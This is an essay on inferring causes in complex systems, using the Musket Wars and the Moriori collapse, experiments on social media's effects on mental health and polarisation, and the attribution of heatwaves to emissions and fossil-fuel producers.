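In the early nineteenth century, European traders sold muskets to the Māori of New Zealand, who until then had fought mostly hand to hand with clubs and spears. Tribes across almost the whole country then went to war with one another, and thousands of people died. Most historians call these conflicts the Musket Wars, a name that implies muskets caused them. Historians still argue about whether they did, even though they know how the wars turned out, while people debating the effects of AI don't yet know the outcome.

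Māori had no central government. They lived in tribes (iwi) made up of smaller kin groups (hapū), and war was an old way of settling quarrels. *Reasons for war*, in the New Zealand government's online encyclopaedia Te Ara, notes that thousands of fortified villages, or pā, survive around the country. A tribe that had suffered a killing or an insult would seek *utu*, which usually means revenge but can also mean restoring balance.

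### How the muskets spread

The first guns came in small numbers from whaling ships. Ngāpuhi, a tribe in the far north, were the first to use them in battle, at Moremonui in 1807 or 1808, and they lost. Their enemies, Ngāti Whātua, ambushed them with hand weapons and took advantage of the time the guns took to reload. According to *Hongi Hika*, on the government history website NZHistory, the future Ngāpuhi leader Hongi Hika survived by hiding in a swamp, but his uncle and two of his brothers died.

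For the next ten years, muskets had little effect on Māori warfare. *Tribal Guns, Tribal Gunners* (Bentley, 1997), a University of Waikato thesis, used missionaries' journals to establish that between 1814 and 1818 Ngāpuhi fired them mainly to greet visitors, salute ships and honour dead chiefs. Most of the muskets were cheap guns that British makers produced for export, often from parts the army had rejected. They were still expensive for the buyers. In 1813, a musket at North Cape cost eight pigs and 120 baskets of potatoes.

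More whalers began to call around 1818. Their favourite harbour was the Bay of Islands, in Ngāpuhi territory, and for several years Ngāpuhi would trade only for guns and powder. British naval visitors estimated the bay had 500 muskets in 1820. That year Hongi travelled to England with a missionary, met King George IV, and on the way home traded most of his presents in Sydney for 300 muskets. Estimates for the bay in 1821 range from 1,000 to 2,000 muskets, so Hongi's famous purchase made up 15 to 30 per cent of the total.

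The great raids had started before that journey. In 1818 Hongi and another Ngāpuhi chief, Te Morenga, led separate expeditions down the east coast. Hongi's men destroyed 50 villages, and the raiders brought home about 2,000 captives. Between 1821 and 1825 Hongi defeated Ngāti Pāoa at Auckland, the Waikato tribes, Te Arawa at Rotorua and finally Ngāti Whātua, who had won at Moremonui.

The captives grew potatoes and prepared flax. Hongi traded these for more guns, which he used to take more captives, creating a reinforcing feedback loop. The historian Matthew Wright, quoted in the blog post *musket wars wright and ballara* (2009), notes that slaves in the potato fields also freed men to join larger war parties. Some Māori starved while their leaders sold pork and potatoes to the ships.

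Other tribes had to buy guns or risk the same treatment. The fighting also spread through migration, because a defeated tribe often moved onto someone else's land. Waikato drove out Ngāti Toa in 1821, and the Ngāti Toa chief Te Rauparaha led his people south, settled near Cook Strait and later conquered much of the South Island. Bentley counts forty major migrations. *Firearms on the fringe of empire* (Hepburn-Roper, 2022) uses cargo lists from Sydney newspapers to show that traders exported more than 18,000 muskets to New Zealand in the 1830s, far more than Hongi's 300.

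### How many people died

In *Musket wars*, another Te Ara entry, Keane considers about 20,000 deaths likely, including indirect ones, but says the true number is unknown. NZHistory puts the Māori population at perhaps 100,000, so the wars may have killed one in five. Some early writers claimed 60,000 to 80,000 deaths, and a speaker whose address is in the newspaper archive Papers Past blamed firearms for 80,000. Such high tolls would be hard to believe in a population of 100,000.

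In *Taua* ("war party", 2003), her study of the wars, the historian Angela Ballara rejected the high figures. Rawiri Taonui's review in New Zealand Books summarises her evidence. Writers had raised the toll at Kaiapoi in the South Island from between 300 and 500 to more than 1,400, and at Te Totara from 60 to 1,000. They had also taken empty land as a sign of slaughter, although tribes commonly left a dangerous district and returned later. The corrections for these two battles don't provide a new total, but they are large enough to cast doubt on any total based on early reports.

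### Muskets, potatoes or custom

The oldest explanation is that European weapons had a "fatal impact" on Māori, who bought as many guns and killed as many rivals as they could. *The forgotten wars* (Crosby, 2020) still treats the musket as central and emphasises the havoc that the first tribes with guns caused among those without them.

A second explanation is the potato, also a European import. Men had to grow kūmara, the traditional sweet potato, because its cultivation involved ritual, and this left them less time for war. Women and slaves could grow potatoes, which also yielded more food per hectare. War parties could carry the surplus and travel much further. Ballara and another historian, James Belich, argue that potatoes contributed more to the bloodshed than muskets did.

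Ballara's main argument, however, is that warfare was already part of Māori politics, that these wars were about *tikanga* (customary law and practice) and often settled old scores, and that most of them would have happened without muskets. She accepts that the guns made fighting more destructive, but not by as much as earlier writers assumed.

None of the three explains the timing alone. Māori had owned muskets for at least ten years before the great raids. They had potatoes too, since a tribe that could trade 120 baskets of them for one gun in 1813 clearly had a surplus. Custom was older than either, so it can't explain why such destructive wars came after 1818. More ships did come around then, which increased the supply of guns. But the population had also been growing and using up resources, which NZHistory gives as a reason for more conflict. That could have made tribes both fight more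 and want guns more.

Ballara answers that the change was smaller than it looks. She argues that long expeditions were common before muskets, and that at least two tribes made them in this period with relatively few guns. Te Morenga's war party of 1818 also had few, only 35 muskets among 800 men, but Bentley attributes its success to the fear they caused. In Bentley's account, the early raiders shot a few leading warriors in front of people who had never seen a gun. One Ngāpuhi veteran of an 1819 raid, whose party had four guns, described a defender's death as "just like a pigeon falling out of a tree". The other defenders thought a god had killed him, and they stopped resisting. If Bentley is right, the number of muskets is a poor measure of their effect, at least the first time an enemy faced them.

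At Moremonui, a tribe with a few slow guns lost to a good ambush, but that defeat is little evidence of what hundreds of guns could do. Even a large advantage in guns did not guarantee victory. At Auckland in 1821, Hongi had about 1,000 muskets against the defenders' 100, yet they charged and forced his men back. He recovered by using a traditional wedge formation, from which gunmen could step out to fire and then withdraw. Such tactics mattered because even a good army musket was accurate only to about 75 metres and misfired roughly three times in ten, and most of Hongi's were worse.

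Moremonui is also the best evidence for Ballara's view of motives, since it left Hongi with dead relatives to avenge. NZHistory's *The Musket Wars* reports the historian Tom Brooking's similar argument that Hongi acted from Māori motives such as *utu*. But Hongi did not get his revenge until 1825, and he used guns to get it. A customary motive and a new weapon could both have been necessary for what happened.

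In 1819 Hongi and Te Morenga led two branches of Ngāpuhi against each other. Both sides had access to muskets, but according to Keane they fought with traditional weapons because they were close kin and wanted to avoid heavy losses. This supports Ballara, because Māori custom governed when people used the new technology. It also suggests that muskets mattered, because men who knew the weapon well expected it to kill more of them than traditional weapons would.

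Large battles became rare in the 1830s, even though traders delivered those 18,000 muskets in the same decade. If guns by themselves caused war, the fighting should have increased. NZHistory attributes the decline to the end of easy victories once every tribe was armed with muskets. Māori also rebuilt their pā for gunfire, with a trench and firing position behind the inner fence. Bentley describes battles within the Bay of Islands after 1830 in which men fired thousands of rounds from a safe distance and withdrew after a few casualties. The danger therefore seems to have come more from the unequal distribution of muskets than from their number.

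The order of events in different regions fits this account. Ngāpuhi dominance faded in the mid-1820s as their rivals armed, Waikato drove back a Ngāpuhi invasion in 1832, and Te Rauparaha found the southern tribe Ngāi Tahu much harder to fight once they had guns. But exhaustion, European diseases and missionary influence also grew over those years, and nobody has separated their effects from that of the balance of arms. Bentley writes that the gun trade generated wars in Hawaii, Tonga, Tahiti and Samoa too, which makes an explanation based only on Māori society less likely. But visiting ships also brought other things to those islands, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of guns either.

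Much of the dispute with Ballara concerns two different outcomes, whether the wars happened and how many people died in them. She may well be right that most of the quarrels would have led to war anyway, but muskets could still account for most of the deaths. Suppose, for illustration, that the same wars would have killed 8,000 people without muskets and killed 20,000 with them. The share of deaths attributable to muskets would be 1 − 8/20, or 60 per cent, even though muskets had not started any of the wars. Taonui, who admires Ballara's book, suspects that she underrates the weapon where only one side had it. The high prices that Māori paid for muskets support him, since they had a clear idea of what a musket was worth in war, and some went hungry to get one.

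### The Chatham Islands

On the mainland, the wars were a catastrophe but not a general collapse of Māori society. Although some tribes lost their land, the tribal system survived, and in the 1860s Māori fought a long war against the British Crown. The Moriori of the Chatham Islands, about 800 kilometres to the east, did suffer a collapse, meaning a rapid, lasting and large loss of social organisation.

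Moriori had lived on the islands for centuries and followed a law against killing, which they attributed to an ancestor named Nunuku. Before the invasion, European sealers brought diseases and wiped out the seals that Moriori used for food and winter clothing, and the Moriori population fell from at least 2,000 to about 1,700. In late 1835, some 900 people of two Māori tribes, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, arrived on a British ship, the *Rodney*. Moriori fed them and nursed them back to health, but the newcomers then began to take the land.

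About 1,000 Moriori met to decide what to do. Te Ara's *The British* reports that the younger men wanted to fight, since they outnumbered the invaders two to one, but the elders insisted that Nunuku's law was sacred. The New Zealand Government's *Deed of Settlement of Historical Claims* (2020), which contains a history agreed between Moriori and the Crown, states that the invaders attacked as soon as Moriori returned to their villages. They killed around 300 people, about one in six, enslaved the rest, and forbade them to marry or have children.

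Moriori elders recorded 1,561 deaths between 1835 and 1863, and only 101 people remained in 1862, a fall of about 94 per cent in less than thirty years. Roughly a fifth of the recorded deaths came from the first killings, and the rest came later from violence, disease and what Moriori called *kongenge*, or despair. The language fell out of everyday use, and in 1870 a court awarded more than 97 per cent of the land to Māori claimants. Moriori survived the collapse, although many people later believed they had died out. Te Tari Whakatau, the government office for Treaty settlements, lists 872 adults and 860 children on the tribe's register. Moriori have revived parts of their language and opened a new meeting place on the main island.

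Muskets probably made little difference to the killing itself, because the victims had decided not to fight and clubs would have been enough. The stronger link is indirect. Te Ara's *Chatham Islands* traces it to the 1820s, when Waikato war parties with muskets put pressure on several tribes in Taranaki, on the west coast of the North Island. These tribes moved south to Cook Strait, where they quarrelled over the spoils of war, and two of them looked for somewhere else to live. They had heard that the Chathams had plenty of food and people who would not resist. Through this chain of events, the arms race harmed people who had taken no part in it.

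The Taranaki tribes might have stayed at home without muskets, but defeated tribes had sometimes migrated before muskets arrived, so Ballara's argument also applies here. The European ship is at least as plausible a cause, since the invaders used one to reach the islands and had learned about them from people who had sailed with sealers. Nunuku's law also affected the outcome, as did the invaders' choice to kill and enslave the people who had fed them. The British government had chances to limit the damage. Its representative in New Zealand, James Busby, warned in 1836 that the expedition might end in the "extermination or enslavement" of Moriori, but the authorities in New South Wales did nothing. Britain annexed the islands in 1842, but the slavery continued for another twenty years.

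### A real cause with a disputed share

Even the historians who disagree most about these wars agree that muskets made them more destructive. The 1819 battle, the one-sided victories of the early 1820s and the stalemate once both sides had guns all support this conclusion. The musket was therefore a contributing cause of the deaths on the mainland, and probably a more distant cause of the Moriori collapse. The objection that causes are too entangled to identify fails here, at least in its strongest form.

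It succeeds against any claim about how much of the catastrophe muskets caused. Māori traded potatoes for muskets, used the muskets to take captives, and made the captives grow more potatoes, so there is no single correct way to divide the deaths among these causes. Even the simpler question of how many people would have died without muskets still has no agreed answer after two centuries, because nobody knows how deadly the same quarrels would have been with clubs.

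Someone who warned in 1815 that muskets would bring disaster to New Zealand would have been right, even without knowing how much of the disaster muskets would cause. The warning could have been a reason to limit the gun trade or help tribes that had no guns. It would have been much harder to predict that the Moriori, on the distant Chatham Islands, would suffer the worst loss twenty years later.

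## Social media and democracy: what experiments can and cannot show

Researchers can study the effects of social media by paying some people to stop using it and comparing them with people who carry on. They cannot run a similar experiment on the role of muskets in the Musket Wars. Critics say social media has worsened young people's mental health and damaged democracy through political hatred, false news and distrust of elections. Few recent claims about how a technology affects society have prompted so many careful studies, yet scholars still disagree about what the results mean. Much of the disagreement is about whether researchers can infer the effect on a whole society from effects on individuals.

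### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook started at Harvard in February 2004 and admitted other American colleges a few at a time before opening to the general public in September 2006. *Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) uses this staggered arrival as a natural experiment, in which events outside the researchers' control expose some people to a technology earlier than others. It matches the arrival dates at 775 colleges to seventeen rounds of a national survey of students' health.

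Their method is called difference-in-differences. Suppose an index of poor mental health rises by 3 points between two surveys at a college that got Facebook in the meantime, and by 1 point at a college that was still waiting for it. The estimated effect of Facebook is the difference, 2 points. A recession would affect both colleges, so the subtraction removes its effect. The method also removes the effect of a heavy workload at one college, provided it stays constant, because only changes are compared.

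The estimate is right only if the two colleges would have changed by the same amount without Facebook. Students at the early colleges might have been getting worse faster anyway, so the three economists also allowed for steady trends that differed between colleges. Separately, they compared students at the same college with different lengths of exposure to the site.

They found that Facebook's arrival raised the index by 0.085 standard deviations. A standard deviation measures how much people's scores typically vary, and a change of this size would move an average student from 50th to about 53rd in a group of 100. The effect was around 22 per cent as large as that of losing a job, and equivalent to 2 more students in every 100 having depression, on top of the 25 who already had it. The harm seems to have come from unflattering comparisons with other students. It was greater for students who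 lived off campus or did not belong to a fraternity or sorority. Facebook also changed students' beliefs about how much their peers drank.

Braghieri and colleagues also calculated, under assumptions they call relatively strong, that Facebook accounts for about 24 per cent of the rise in severe depression among college students over two decades. Because causes interact, this doesn't mean that other causes account for exactly 76 per cent. The calculation also applies an effect from 2004–2006, when the site was much simpler, to later years. The 0.085 figure is not a precise estimate for today's platforms, but it is strong evidence that the early site harmed some students.

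 The students also reported their own symptoms, which they may have remembered badly.

Whole campuses took up Facebook quickly, so the estimate includes the effects students had on one another. For example, a student without an account could miss a party that others had arranged on the site. But the method subtracts anything that happened at every college at once. If Facebook had changed the national culture in those years, students at colleges still waiting for it would have been affected too, and the comparison would have missed the change.

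### Experiments during an election

The largest experiments on social media's effects on democracy come from the 2020 US presidential election, when Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave academics unusual access to its data. In *The effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 election*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2024) recruited 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users who spent more than 15 minutes a day on the platform. They offered a random 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off it for the six weeks before the vote, and the rest $25 to stay off for one week. The $150 offer cut daily use by about 83 per cent compared with the $25 offer.

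Leaving Facebook or Instagram had little effect on political hostility. Affective polarisation, the gap between people's feelings about their own party and about the other one, fell by 0.031 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.030 for Instagram. Neither result was statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of outcomes they had tested. They could rule out effects above 0.04 standard deviations on polarisation over policy and on belief in the election's legitimacy, and a change in turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points.

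Other effects were clearer. People who left Facebook signed fewer online petitions and posted less about politics, and an index of their political participation fell by 0.167 standard deviations. They knew less about recent news, though they may also have believed fewer false stories. Leaving Facebook may have lowered Donald Trump's share of the two-party vote within the sample by about 1.16 points, but this result just missed the researchers' threshold for significance. Joe Biden won Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin by less than a point each, so an effect of that size could matter if it were real and held beyond the sample. But Meta had invited 10.6 million Facebook users, and fewer than 1 in 500 ended up in the main sample.

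In related experiments, people stayed on the platforms while researchers changed their feeds, the streams of posts that an algorithm selects and orders for each user. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed instead. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports that this changed the political content people saw and reduced their engagement, but had no detectable effect on their polarisation or political attitudes. Brendan Nyhan and colleagues (2023) reduced the number of posts from like-minded sources, and polarisation did not fall either.

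Meta took emergency measures against false and inflammatory posts around the election. In a 2024 letter to *Science*, Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues pointed out that these measures overlapped with the chronological-feed experiment, and that the share of untrustworthy news in American users' feeds fell during that time. The control group may therefore have seen less untrustworthy news than the algorithm would normally have shown them. This makes the experiment weaker evidence that the ordinary algorithm doesn't polarise people, though it doesn't show that it does. The deactivation experiment was less exposed to this problem, because Meta restored the last accounts on 4 November, the day after the vote.

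Some researchers have run experiments without a platform's cooperation. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues built a browser extension that reordered people's feeds on X, formerly Twitter, for *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization* (2024), which *Science* published in 2025. A language model scored each political post for signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic practices, such as support for political violence. For a week in the summer of 2024, the extension pushed hostile posts down some participants' feeds and added them to others'. In all, 1,256 people completed the study.

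People who saw fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Both estimates are uncertain, and the first could be anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06. Piccardi and colleagues equate these changes with about three years of the long-term growth in American polarisation. Changes in anger and sadness appeared while people were scrolling, but not in the survey afterwards.

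This sounds much larger than the result of the deactivation experiment, partly because the two results are presented differently. Allcott and colleagues cite an estimate that affective polarisation has grown by 0.021 standard deviations a year since 1978. At that rate, their own 0.031 for Facebook equals about a year and a half of growth. The two teams measured polarisation differently, so the comparison is rough, but an effect "close to zero" and one worth "three years" may be fairly close in size.

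### How interference hides an effect

These experiments compare treated people with untreated ones. The comparison measures the full effect only if treating one person doesn't affect anyone else. If treatment does affect others, which is called *interference*, the comparison misses part of the effect.

In an invented country of 10 million people, everyone uses the same platform. Hostility towards the other party is scored from 0 to 100, and without the platform everyone would score 40. Each person's own reading on the platform adds 1 point to their hostility. Everyone else's use adds another 9, because politicians learn that insults attract attention, television repeats the insults, and friends bring them up at dinner. Everyone therefore scores 50.

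Researchers then pay 5,000 people to leave for six weeks. At most, these people lose the 1 point that came from their own reading. They still have the same politicians, television and friends, since 99.95 per cent of the country is still on the platform. Their hostility falls to about 49 while the control group stays at about 50, so the researchers measure an effect of 1 point, although the platform's true effect is 10.

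In symbols, a person's hostility is

40 + d·u + s·U

where u is 1 for someone who uses the platform and 0 for someone who doesn't, and U is the share of the population that uses it. Here d, the direct effect, is 1, and s, the effect of everyone's use, is 9. Both groups live in the same country and so have the same U. Subtracting one group's hostility from the other's cancels s and leaves only d.

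A larger sample does not solve the problem. If a random half of the country left the platform, U would fall to 0.5. Hostility would be 44.5 among those who left and 45.5 among those who stayed, so the measured difference would still be 1, although hostility had fallen sharply in both groups. If the platform affected hostility only through public life, and so affected users and non-users equally, d would be 0 and the researchers would find no difference, whether s was 0, 9 or 30.

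To measure s, researchers need places or groups with different values of U. They could take whole towns off the platform, for example, though people there would still watch national television. Facebook's arrival at colleges provided this variation by changing U for entire campuses.

Researchers have measured a large spillover at least once. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Facebook showed American users a message that let them announce they had voted and see how many others had. The message produced about 60,000 extra votes among the people who received it and another 280,000 through their friends.

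### What small effects are evidence of

Bak-Coleman and colleagues argue that interference is one of several reasons why experiments on individuals tend to underestimate what social media does to a society. Another is *hysteresis*, which means that removing a cause does not undo its effect. If long-time users of the language app Duolingo stopped for a week, they would still speak the language, so the experiment would miss what the app had taught them. The length of an experiment also matters. Smokers who quit for two weeks become irritable and gain weight, which could make smoking look beneficial.

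There is now direct evidence from X that turning off an algorithmic feed does not undo the effects of turning it on. In 2023, Gauthier and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on moved opinions on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. For instance, they became 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable. Among people already using the algorithm, switching it off had no comparable effect.

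The accounts that people followed help to explain the difference. The algorithm led users to follow conservative activists, and those who already followed such accounts kept following them after switching it off. An experiment that only removed the algorithm would not have detected this influence. However, people had chosen their original feeds themselves, and the 24 per cent who had picked the chronological one may have reacted differently from the rest.

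Bak-Coleman and colleagues take this study as a sign that algorithms have lopsided effects on both political opinions and polarisation. The results support this claim only for opinions, since neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off significantly changed affective polarisation.

Other researchers treat small measured effects as evidence that the effects on society are small. Nyhan and colleagues argued that their results for individuals were informative about society. A Cato Institute brief on political advertising on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 reports that $1,000 of extra spending produced at most 30 net votes, and concludes that the findings contradict claims that digital advertising is likely to sway elections substantially. Allcott and colleagues are more cautious, warning that removing Facebook altogether could change how people get information and what the media cover,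 but they still think their results should inform beliefs about the last weeks of a major campaign.

There is a good case for taking the small effects seriously, because many popular claims are about how what people read changes their own attitudes. The "echo chamber" theory, for example, says people come to hate the other party because they read too much from their own side. When researchers removed much of that reading and the hatred stayed the same, the theory became less likely, at least as an explanation of changes over a few months. Affective polarisation was also growing in the United States long before Facebook existed, so social media can't be its only cause.

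Interactions can also make an effect smaller. Two parties' advertisements may each win votes but largely cancel each other out. Bak-Coleman and colleagues give the example of the notes that users of X can attach to misleading posts. Such labels reduce sharing in experiments, but on the platform they often appear after a false post has spread, so their overall effect is much smaller than the experiments suggest.

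Still, s can be large even when d is close to zero. Politicians respond to likes and shares, which people can give without changing their minds. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite research by Jeremy Frimer and others, who measured a 23 per cent rise in incivility among American politicians on Twitter and attributed it partly to the approval that rude tweets received. This rudeness reaches both people who leave the platform and people who stay, so a deactivation experiment can't detect its effect.

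A small direct effect could also grow if polarisation spreads between friends. If it spread as strongly as voting did in the Facebook experiment, the effect of leaving Facebook would rise from 0.031 standard deviations to about 0.18, or more than eight years of growth in polarisation at the long-term rate. Nobody has measured how strongly polarisation spreads, and the true multiplier could be below 1. The experiments still weaken the case that Facebook harms democracy mainly by radicalising its readers, but they barely test whether it does so by changing politicians and newspapers.

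### Australia's age limit

Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required ten large platforms, including TikTok, Instagram and YouTube, to take reasonable steps to stop children under 16 from having accounts. The law doesn't forbid children to use social media, so a 14-year-old can still watch YouTube without an account (Geraghty and Goldstein, 2026, *New Australian Law Restricts Social Media for Kids. Is It Working?*). In principle, studying the law could reveal effects that experiments on individuals miss, because the law also applies to a child's friends.

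So far, few children have left the restricted platforms. The eSafety Commissioner's *Early days, early insights* (2026) compares the answers of 803 children aged 10 to 15 before the law took effect and about three months later. The share with an account on a restricted platform fell from 52.4 to 42.1 per cent, but the share using one fell only from 85.9 to 81.5 per cent. Half of those who kept an account said one reason was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age. Most children reported little or no change in their wellbeing, but since most were still using social media, this is almost no evidence about whether it harms them.

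*Assessing early effects of Australia's Social Media Minimum Age Act* (Barnes, Hall and colleagues, 2026) followed 408 adolescents. Its main analysis compared teenagers just below the age limit with those just above it, who should otherwise be very similar, and found no clear jump in use. A crude difference-in-differences would give an 18-point reduction from the law, because daily use fell from 78 to 69 per cent among those aged 14 and 15 and rose from 80 to 89 per cent among those over 16.

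Their sample was so small that they could easily have missed a moderate effect. They had planned it to detect a difference as large as 90 per cent daily use on one side of the age limit and 45 per cent on the other. Interference is also a problem. A 15-year-old and a 16-year-old often share a classroom, and if the younger one stops posting, the older one has less to look at. Use could then fall on both sides of the limit without producing a jump between them.

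Children's beliefs about one another changed more than their behaviour did. The share who thought most children their age use social media fell from 85.1 to 74.0 per cent, and fewer thought that those without it were missing out. Parents also felt less pressure to allow what other parents allow. These are early signs of a collective effect, which could make it easier for more children to leave social media later. But the eSafety Commissioner's surveys had no control group, and publicity around the law may have changed what children thought they ought to answer.

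### Questions that experiments leave open

Experiments are fairly good at measuring social media's effects on individuals. An American who left Facebook for the last weeks of the 2020 campaign would probably have known less about the news and taken less part in politics online, but would have disliked the other party about as much as before. Moving hostile posts down a feed makes people slightly warmer towards their opponents for at least a few days. Facebook's arrival also harmed some college students' mental health, although that evidence comes from a natural experiment.

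Whether social media has made American democracy worse is still an open question. No experiment has compared the country with a version of itself in which politicians, journalists and voters all went without social media. A trial of AI-generated disinformation would have the same problem, and disinformation is only one of several harms that may interact. Bak-Coleman and colleagues recommend combining experiments with observation and models of how behaviour spreads, because each method depends on different assumptions. They also recommend assigning whole groups of connected people to a treatment, as a University of Cambridge trial of teenagers' social media use is doing.

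Government restrictions on social media may unintentionally provide a better test. Indonesia and Brazil have followed Australia in adopting them, and Britain announced plans for a similar law in June 2026. If such laws take effect at different times and platforms enforce them, researchers could compare countries as Braghieri and colleagues compared colleges. But they would have far fewer countries than the 775 colleges in that study, and the countries would differ from one another much more than American colleges do.

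## Heatwaves and climate change: finding a cause in a complex system

Scientists can identify causes even in a system as complex as the climate. In work called event attribution, researchers have estimated how much human emissions raised the odds of each of more than 200 heatwaves. They can't keep carbon dioxide away from half the world and compare it with the other half, because everyone lives in the same atmosphere. Weather is also chaotic, so two days that begin almost identically can lead to very different months.

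### The odds of a summer like 2003

In the summer of 2003, much of Europe was hotter than in any year since instrumental records began in 1851. The press release *Human Activity to Blame For 2003 Heatwave* (2004) links the heat to more than 27,000 excess deaths. In *Human Contribution to the European Heatwave of 2003*, Stott, Stone and Allen (2004) asked how much emissions had changed the probability of such a summer, rather than whether emissions had caused it. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Heat wave risk rising with emissions*, they considered the atmosphere too chaotic for a simple causal link.

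They first defined the event. Exactly the same weather never happens twice, so they counted any summer whose average temperature across a large part of Europe and the Mediterranean was at least 1.6°C above the 1961–1990 mean. Only the summer of 2003 had passed that threshold.

They then needed p1, the probability of passing the threshold in the world as it is. One case in a century and a half is too few to estimate this by counting, so they used the climate model HadCM3. They ran it with human emissions of greenhouse gases and other pollutants, and with natural influences such as volcanic eruptions and changes in the Sun. They estimated p0, the probability without human influence, by leaving out the human emissions.

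The last step was to calculate the attributable fraction, 1 − p0/p1. Stott and colleagues' best estimate was 0.75, which means that emissions had made such a summer four times as likely. The Encyclopedia of the Environment's *Attribution of singular weather events to climate change* gives the range as 2 to 10 times, or a fraction between 0.5 and 0.9. Stott and colleagues were more than 90 per cent confident that the risk had at least doubled. A fraction of 0.75 means that about three of every four summers this hot in the climate of the time would not have been so hot without emissions, not that emissions supplied three quarters of the heat.

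The IPCC (2007), the United Nations' climate science panel, listed weaknesses in the estimate. Stott and colleagues had assumed that emissions raised the average summer temperature but did not make summers more variable. If hot weather dries the soil, and dry soil lets the air get hotter still, extreme summers could become more common than the rise in the average alone implies. Slow natural changes in the Atlantic might also have warmed Europe in those years. The estimate applied to whole summers over a large region, so it was of little use for explaining a hot week in one city.

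Estimating probabilities also gets around part of Wagner's argument about nonlinear systems. In his two-variable example, whether the system circles forever after x₁ is pushed from 0.5 to 0.9 depends on x₂. Suppose x₂ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Without the push, the system circles whenever x₂ is above 0.866, or 13.4 per cent of the time. With the push, it circles whenever x₂ is above 0.436, or 56.4 per cent of the time. The attributable fraction is 1 − 13.4/56.4, or 76 per cent. Calculating it requires knowing the equations and how often each value of x₂ comes up, but not the value of x₂ in any single case. A climate model provides rough versions of the equations and these frequencies.

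### Necessary but not sufficient

A fraction of 75 per cent can sound as if emissions were most of what it took to produce the heatwave. Alexis Hannart and colleagues (2016), in *Causal Counterfactual Theory for the Attribution of Weather and Climate-Related Events*, made its meaning more exact with two definitions from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. A cause is *necessary* if the event would not have happened without it. It is *sufficient* if adding it to a world that lacked it would have produced the event. Each is a matter of degree, so each has a probability:

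probability of necessity = 1 − p0/p1

probability of sufficiency = 1 − (1 − p1)/(1 − p0)

These formulas hold if no third factor drives both emissions and heatwaves, and if emissions never prevent a heatwave that would otherwise have happened. The formula for necessity is the same as the formula for the attributable fraction.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that emissions raise the chance of an extreme summer from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 250. When such a summer occurs, the probability that emissions were necessary for it is 75 per cent, but the probability that they were sufficient is 0.3 per cent. Most summers with the same emissions are not extreme, because an extreme summer also requires unusual weather.

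The balance between necessity and sufficiency changes if the event is defined as at least one such summer in a century. Its probability rises from 9.5 to 33 per cent, so emissions are 71 per cent likely to be necessary and 26 per cent likely to be sufficient. A court dealing with past damage would mostly want to know about necessity, whereas a government deciding whether to build cooling centres needs to know about sufficiency, because it is planning for what emissions will cause. The same distinction applies to the warnings about AI. AI could be almost necessary for a particular collapse but far from sufficient, in which case many societies would use it heavily without collapsing.

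### From one heatwave to 180 producers

For two decades researchers mostly studied one event at a time. In *Systematic attribution of heatwaves to the emissions of carbon majors*, Quilcaille, Gudmundsson and colleagues (2025) analysed all 226 heatwaves that an international disaster database recorded between 2000 and 2023. For each heatwave, they averaged the daily temperatures over the recorded dates and places, and calculated the same average for other years. They then fitted a statistical distribution that shifts as the global temperature rises, and used it to estimate the probability of the heatwave in the climate when it happened and in the climate of 1850–1900. They combined estimates from observations and climate models.

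They dropped nine heatwaves because the distribution fitted badly. Three more failed a test of Granger causality, which checks whether one series of measurements helps to predict another better than the second series' own past does alone. A later step removed one more, leaving 213. A confounder can make the Granger test give a wrong result, but the test needs no simulated world, so it fails for different reasons than a climate model does. *Granger causal inference for climate change attribution* (2024) recommends using both kinds of method, since agreement between them justifies more confidence.

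Climate change made all 213 heatwaves hotter and more likely. The smallest effect was on one in India in May 2006, which became 22 per cent more likely, an attributable fraction of 18 per cent. The median heatwave of 2000–2009 became about 20 times as likely, and that of 2010–2019 about 200 times as likely. The best estimate for 55 of the 213 was that they became at least 10,000 times as likely, and Quilcaille and colleagues describe these heatwaves as virtually impossible without climate change.

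Such large ratios are very uncertain. For the American part of the 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave, the best estimate is above 10,000 but the lower limit is 7. This uncertainty has much less effect on the attributable fraction, which is already 86 per cent at a ratio of 7 and can't go above 100. The team can therefore be fairly sure that the heatwave wouldn't have happened without climate change, even without knowing precisely how rare it would once have been.

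The study then traces the warming to the companies and states that produced the fuel. It covers 180 "carbon majors", the largest producers of fossil fuels and cement, and counts the emissions from customers' use of their products as theirs. It uses a simplified climate model to calculate how warm the world would have been without each producer's emissions. The 180 producers account for 0.67°C of the about 1.30°C of warming by 2023, including 0.33°C from the 14 largest. All 180 also account for about half of the extra heat in the heatwaves.

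The results for single producers are more surprising. Carbon Brief's *Study links world's top oil and gas firms to 200 more intense heatwaves* reports that Saudi Aramco's emissions made the average heatwave 0.04°C hotter but made 51 heatwaves at least 10,000 times more likely. Emissions from Elgaugol, the smallest producer on the list, did the same for 16. A ratio can be enormous when the original probability is close to zero. If a heatwave had a one in a billion chance each year, making it 10,000 times more likely would raise that only to one in 100,000. Several producers can each make the same heatwave at least 10,000 times more likely, so the ratios are not shares of the blame. The figures in degrees are much easier to interpret.

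Removing a company's emissions in a model also differs from estimating what would have happened if the company had never existed. Without Saudi Aramco, someone else might have sold the oil. The physical calculation has a clear answer because it leaves out that economic question. Quilcaille was careful about the difference when he spoke to *Nature*, as Gizmodo reported: "I cannot as a scientist assign legal responsibilities for these events".

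Only nine of the 226 heatwaves in the database were in Africa, Latin America or the Caribbean, where many more must have gone unreported. The producers' records cover about 75 per cent of historical carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels and cement, so the industry's true contribution is probably larger. But burning fuel also releases particles that cool the climate, and the study could not assign these to individual companies.

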